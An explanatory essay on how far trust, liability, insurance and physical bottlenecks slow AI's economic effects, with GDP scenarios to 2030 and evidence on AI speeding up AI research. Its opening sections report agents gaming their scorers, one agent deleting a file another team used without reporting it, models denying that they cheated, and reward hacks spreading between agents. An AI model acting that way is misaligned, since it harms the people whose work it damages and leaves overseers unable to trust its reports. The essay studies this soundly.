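Honest mistakes are easier to catch than work that an agent has arranged to look right. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The table shows the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios,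 from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences show that developers can make cheating rare. But the model that did best on the Remote Labor Index cheats about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a customer may have to choose between a more capable model and one that cheats less. Even at a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, a company that gave its agents 1,000 similar tasks a day would have about eight cases a day to find.

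Asking an AI agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable way to find out. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' earlier work. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. When agents were given a new problem and no record of teammates' work, 70 percent of those who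 had previously seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record.

These experiments used tests that agents could game, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary office work. But the results suggest that a company shouldn't treat a thousand cooperating agents as a thousand independent workers. Checking a small sample works well when errors are scattered at random, but a cheat that spreads between two checks could affect a large part of the work before anyone notices. Keeping agents from seeing each other's rejected work would be an easy precaution.

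### Who pays when an agent errs

A customer can skip checking an agent's work if someone else will cover the damage from a failure, or if the damage would be small. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour on average, so a two-hour check at that rate costs $44. Skipping it makes sense when the chance of failure times the loss from a failure is below $44. At today's best success rate, the loss would have to be less than $75. With an agent that fails 1 percent of the time, the loss could be as high as $4,400. More reliable agents therefore reduce the need for checking in much everyday work, but not where one error could cost millions.

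A company that uses an agent is usually legally responsible to its customers for what the agent does. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers and users of AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

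Passing the cost on to the AI's developer is harder. Business software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees, which might be a few thousand dollars when the loss is a few million. Courts sometimes let people sue the seller directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim go ahead in 2024 against a company whose software screened job applicants, ruling that it could be sued as the employers' agent. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover only injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company that loses money because of a spreadsheet error still has to rely on its contract.

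Insurance could fill the gap, but some insurers have sought to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

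Insurers have good reason to worry about many customers using the same model. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10,000 through an agent's error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or $1 million, and rarely more than $1.2 million. If all the errors come from a single fault in a shared model, the insurer pays $100 million in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. The average cost is the same, but the insurer has to be able to pay nearly a hundred times as much at once.

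Other insurers sell coverage for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, combines coverage with a safety standard and audits. An insurer that audits agents does some of the checking for all its customers, which could be much cheaper than each customer doing it separately.

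To price these policies, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses, but they can't learn this from public data. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents and rates 3.4 percent of them as severe. But users chose what to report, an AI classified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. Car insurers, by contrast, had decades of claims before driverless taxis arrived. Agents also change every few months, so insurers may learn little about a new version from the record of the previous one.

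Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to absorb such losses to become one of the scarcest things in the economy, and firms that can insure results to earn large profits. Their argument is theoretical, and the survey of workers suggests the shortage hasn't stopped ordinary use of agents. A company that uses an agent for its own data analysis bears the cost of errors itself, as it does with a junior employee. The lack of insurance matters more to an accounting or engineering firm that sells work to others, since one bad result could bankrupt it. Such firms will probably keep a person checking every important result until insurers have several years of claims data, or a developer rich enough to cover the losses offers to do so.

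## What the bottlenecks imply for takeoff speed

A company that develops AI can use agents for its own research without worrying much about liability, since a failed experiment harms only the company. Trust and physical presence therefore slow some parts of a takeoff much more than others, so it helps to separate how fast AI's abilities improve, how fast physical industry can expand, and how fast measured GDP grows.

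AI research is mostly remote work done inside a few firms, which need no license to use their own models and can often test a new training method by running it. They depend on physical work mainly for chips, data centers and power plants. Physical industry faces the embodiment bottleneck directly, and even with capable robots it would probably take a year or more to double. GDP also includes nursing homes, courts and pharmacies, so it is exposed to every bottleneck. AI could therefore improve very fast for years while GDP hardly changed.

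### How much AI speeds up AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a narrower test, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

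AI leading a quarter of the work wouldn't by itself speed up research much. If AI's 26 percent took no time and people spent all their time on the other 74 percent, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

Yet METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a larger effect after examining Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would be a 1.8-fold speed-up. That speed-up fits with the 26 percent share only if AI also cut about a quarter of the time needed for the work that people still lead, which is plausible.

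But the twofold figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A rival explanation is that reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, sped up progress once at each company, at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025, which may be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures.

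Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Writing code was evidently not the bottleneck. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in those weeks, but his remark is weaker evidence than the company's October measurement.

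OpenAI's data show the sharpest break. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the model has had any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

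That doesn't mean AI is now doing seven times as much research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

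Even if AI is speeding up its own development, computing power may limit the speed-up. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, seven for thinking and programming and three for running experiments on scarce chips. Infinitely fast AI researchers would still need three weeks, making the project about 3.3 times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a cap at several times today's pace is still very plausible. Progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled without faster growth in training compute, but this is evidence only against the extreme view that extra research labor barely helps. METR foresaw no major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

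### Whether safety pauses are a trust bottleneck

Leading developers also slowed themselves down in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

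These pauses are a trust bottleneck. The developers wait because they can't yet verify that a more capable model will behave as intended. Unlike most trust bottlenecks, this one acts directly on AI research, so it could slow everything that depends on better AI.

So far the effect has been small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Smaller experiments continued, so researchers could keep improving their methods while the large training run was on hold.

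A shared limit could last much longer. Pachocki proposes that companies commit not to pass certain levels of loss or other measures until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but describes drawbacks to relying on loss. A company could stay under the limit and get more out of reinforcement learning instead, or use the wait to find better training methods. If companies closed these loopholes, the length of the pause would depend on progress in monitoring, which nobody can schedule, and on every serious competitor taking part.

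### Three scenarios for 2030

What better AI would do to GDP depends on how widely people use it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model the American economy to 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is approximately

labor share × share of tasks AI can affect × how often people use it there × productivity gain.

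In the middle scenario, the first three numbers are 0.6, 0.30 and 0.40. AI cuts the cost of a task by 36 percent, so the fourth number, which is the cut in logarithms, is 0.45. Multiplying the four gives about 3 percent.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labor's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output per unit of input on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
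| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the model, trust affects GDP through how often people use AI for tasks it can do, which is 60 percent of the time in the extreme scenario. If distrust held that at 20 percent and everything else, including AI's capabilities, stayed the same, GDP would be about 12 percent higher instead of 43 percent. This estimate uses the model's formulas and assumes that all displaced workers find new jobs.

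The embodiment bottleneck is built into the model, in which AI affects only cognitive work and robotics doesn't advance. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

Research barely accelerates either. The model assumes that research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, including physical ones, so a 32 percent rise in GDP produces a 32 percent rise in research. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but only by 0.6 percent by 2030. That assumption may be reasonable for research in general, where people have to run laboratories, but it fits AI research poorly. The model also leaves out any effect of research on AI's abilities, which Korinek and colleagues set by assumption. They think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

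### Why this model allows 15 percent growth

In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by only 19 percent when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3. In the new paper, which Jones co-wrote, far less capable AI does about half of cognitive work and raises GDP by 32 percent. The two results are compatible because the formula leaves out most of the adjustments that the new model allows.

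The table shows what would happen in an economy like the one in the new model if AI did all cognitive work at no cost. Cognitive labor earns 37 percent of income there, other labor 23 percent and capital 40 percent.

| What can adjust | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Cognitive workers all move to other jobs | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Workers move, and capital grows until its return is back to normal | 4.0 times | 7.1 times |

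The new model uses a σ of 0.5, which helps the economy grow, but capital makes the biggest difference. Former office workers can't produce much as builders or nurses without tools, vehicles and buildings. Once they have this capital, the economy can grow severalfold even though people still do all the physical labor.

Even in the extreme scenario, AI is used only for tasks worth 18 percent of all costs, and it makes them 2.2 times as productive. If jobs and capital stayed fixed, output would rise by 7 percent with σ at 0.3, or 11 percent with σ at 0.5. The full 32 percent gain depends on a much larger capital stock. It falls to 21 percent when Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to expand, and rises to 43 percent when they make capital unlimited. Moving every displaced worker into a new job at once would have about the same effect as unlimited capital.

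The growth rate is so high because the change is fast. AI's share of labor's tasks rises from about 17 percent to 30 percent in the final year. Spread over 30 years, the same 32 percent gain would raise annual growth by less than one percentage point.

Adding that much capital so quickly looks doubtful. In the model, capital is worth about three and a half years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Raising the stock 56 percent above trend between mid-2026 and 2030 would require investing roughly three quarters of GDP, compared with about a quarter in normal times. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which investors worldwide can finance and builders can install within a year or two. Still, slow growth in physical industry would probably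 keep GDP growth well below 15 percent, even if AI were as capable and widely used as the scenario assumes.

### Cowen's case and the case for explosive growth

Cowen has several reasons besides cost disease for guessing that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. Government, universities and other slow adopters already make up a large part of the economy, and their share tends to grow. In teams of people and AI systems, the people will soon be the weakest performers, and they won't be able to use much of the extra intelligence. Higher IQ raises wages only modestly, which suggests that more intelligence alone doesn't raise output much. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though Cowen expects AI to spread faster. Cowen also relies on the long record of growth near 2 percent.

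Cowen says that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make the world very different after a few decades. But thirty years of it would leave income only about 16 percent above the old trend, so most of that difference would have to come from things GDP doesn't measure well.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the opposite case and gives three reasons why AI that could replace most human labor might make growth about ten times faster.

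The first is increasing returns. Doubling all workers and machines roughly doubles output, but more researchers also produce more ideas. With the estimate Korinek and colleagues use, doubling research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 27 percent, so output could rise about 2.5-fold instead of twofold. In today's economy the process stops there, because richer countries don't have proportionally more people. If output could buy more AI workers, each increase in output would lead to a larger one.

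The second reason is that companies could build AI workers much faster than a human population grows, even without new ideas. The third is that automating many tasks within a few years would give a large one-time gain, with extremely fast growth while it lasted.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive and conclude that explosive growth is plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident in it.

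Much of the disagreement is about when AI will be able to replace most workers, including those who do physical work. Cowen is more convincing about the years before that, when people are still the bottleneck. The record of 2 percent growth is less informative about the years after, because it was set by economies that couldn't manufacture workers.

Cowen also argues that market prices don't predict a rapid transformation. Investors who expected one should demand higher returns. But even in the extreme scenario, the net return to capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent by 2030, so a market that gave such a boom a small chance would look almost normal. (Korinek and colleagues say a fuller model could give a substantially larger rise, which would make Cowen's point stronger.)

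Recent forecasts differ just as widely:

- **AI research.** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures and finds that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027. Davidson says an intelligence explosion "could still go either way."
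- **All work.** In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.
- **GDP.** Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and ran the complete answers through their model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030. Cowen's half point a year would give about 2 percent over the same period.

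Todd's extrapolation and Cowen's guess for the next few years could both be right, because Todd's is about AI research and Cowen's is about GDP.

### What the productivity data show

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Software Eating the World?* that making and using software accounted for about half of US labor productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017. Industries that produce software are about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity. The acceleration began years before chatbots became popular, so generative AI can't have started it.

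The effect of AI itself is hard to see because official statistics spread it across software, computing equipment and data instead of counting it separately. A company that rents AI through a cloud subscription often appears to be buying a service rather than investing in capital. Price indexes also miss much of the improvement in quality. According to Bontadini and colleagues, AI is getting cheaper fast enough to suggest that it will spread widely, but their other estimates fit an economy where firms haven't yet reorganized and other tasks still hold back output.

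Even perfect statistics would show little effect from AI so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of labor's tasks and that people used it about a tenth of the time on those tasks. With the productivity gains they assume, AI would have raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, which ordinary fluctuations would easily hide. All three scenarios start from almost the same point, and nearly all of the difference between them comes after 2027. We therefore cannot use today's data to choose between Cowen's forecast and the extreme scenario.

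### Why slow growth wouldn't mean low risk

Bottlenecks that slow GDP growth may do little to prevent harm from AI. A delay at any stage can hold up a new drug, but an attacker may need only one weakness in a hospital's computers. AI that finds such weaknesses is dangerous even if it can't lift a patient or get a license.

Trust bottlenecks also slow law-abiding users more than others. A bank may wait years for insurance before it lets AI agents rewrite its payment software, but a criminal group doesn't need insurance or a regulator's permission. The need for physical presence offers somewhat better protection, since someone who wants to make a weapon still has to obtain materials and build it. It gives much less protection against cyberattacks, fraud, or an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

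These dangers depend mainly on how fast AI's abilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up its own development. If so, they crossed it while AI's total contribution to American productivity was still under half a percent.

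Jones, whose models predict slow growth, has argued for spending much more to reduce AI's risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) compares those risks with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Not all spending would reduce the risk, but Jones finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified even if benefits to future generations are ignored. The calculation depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending would help, and a forecast of 2 percent growth is of very little use in estimating either.
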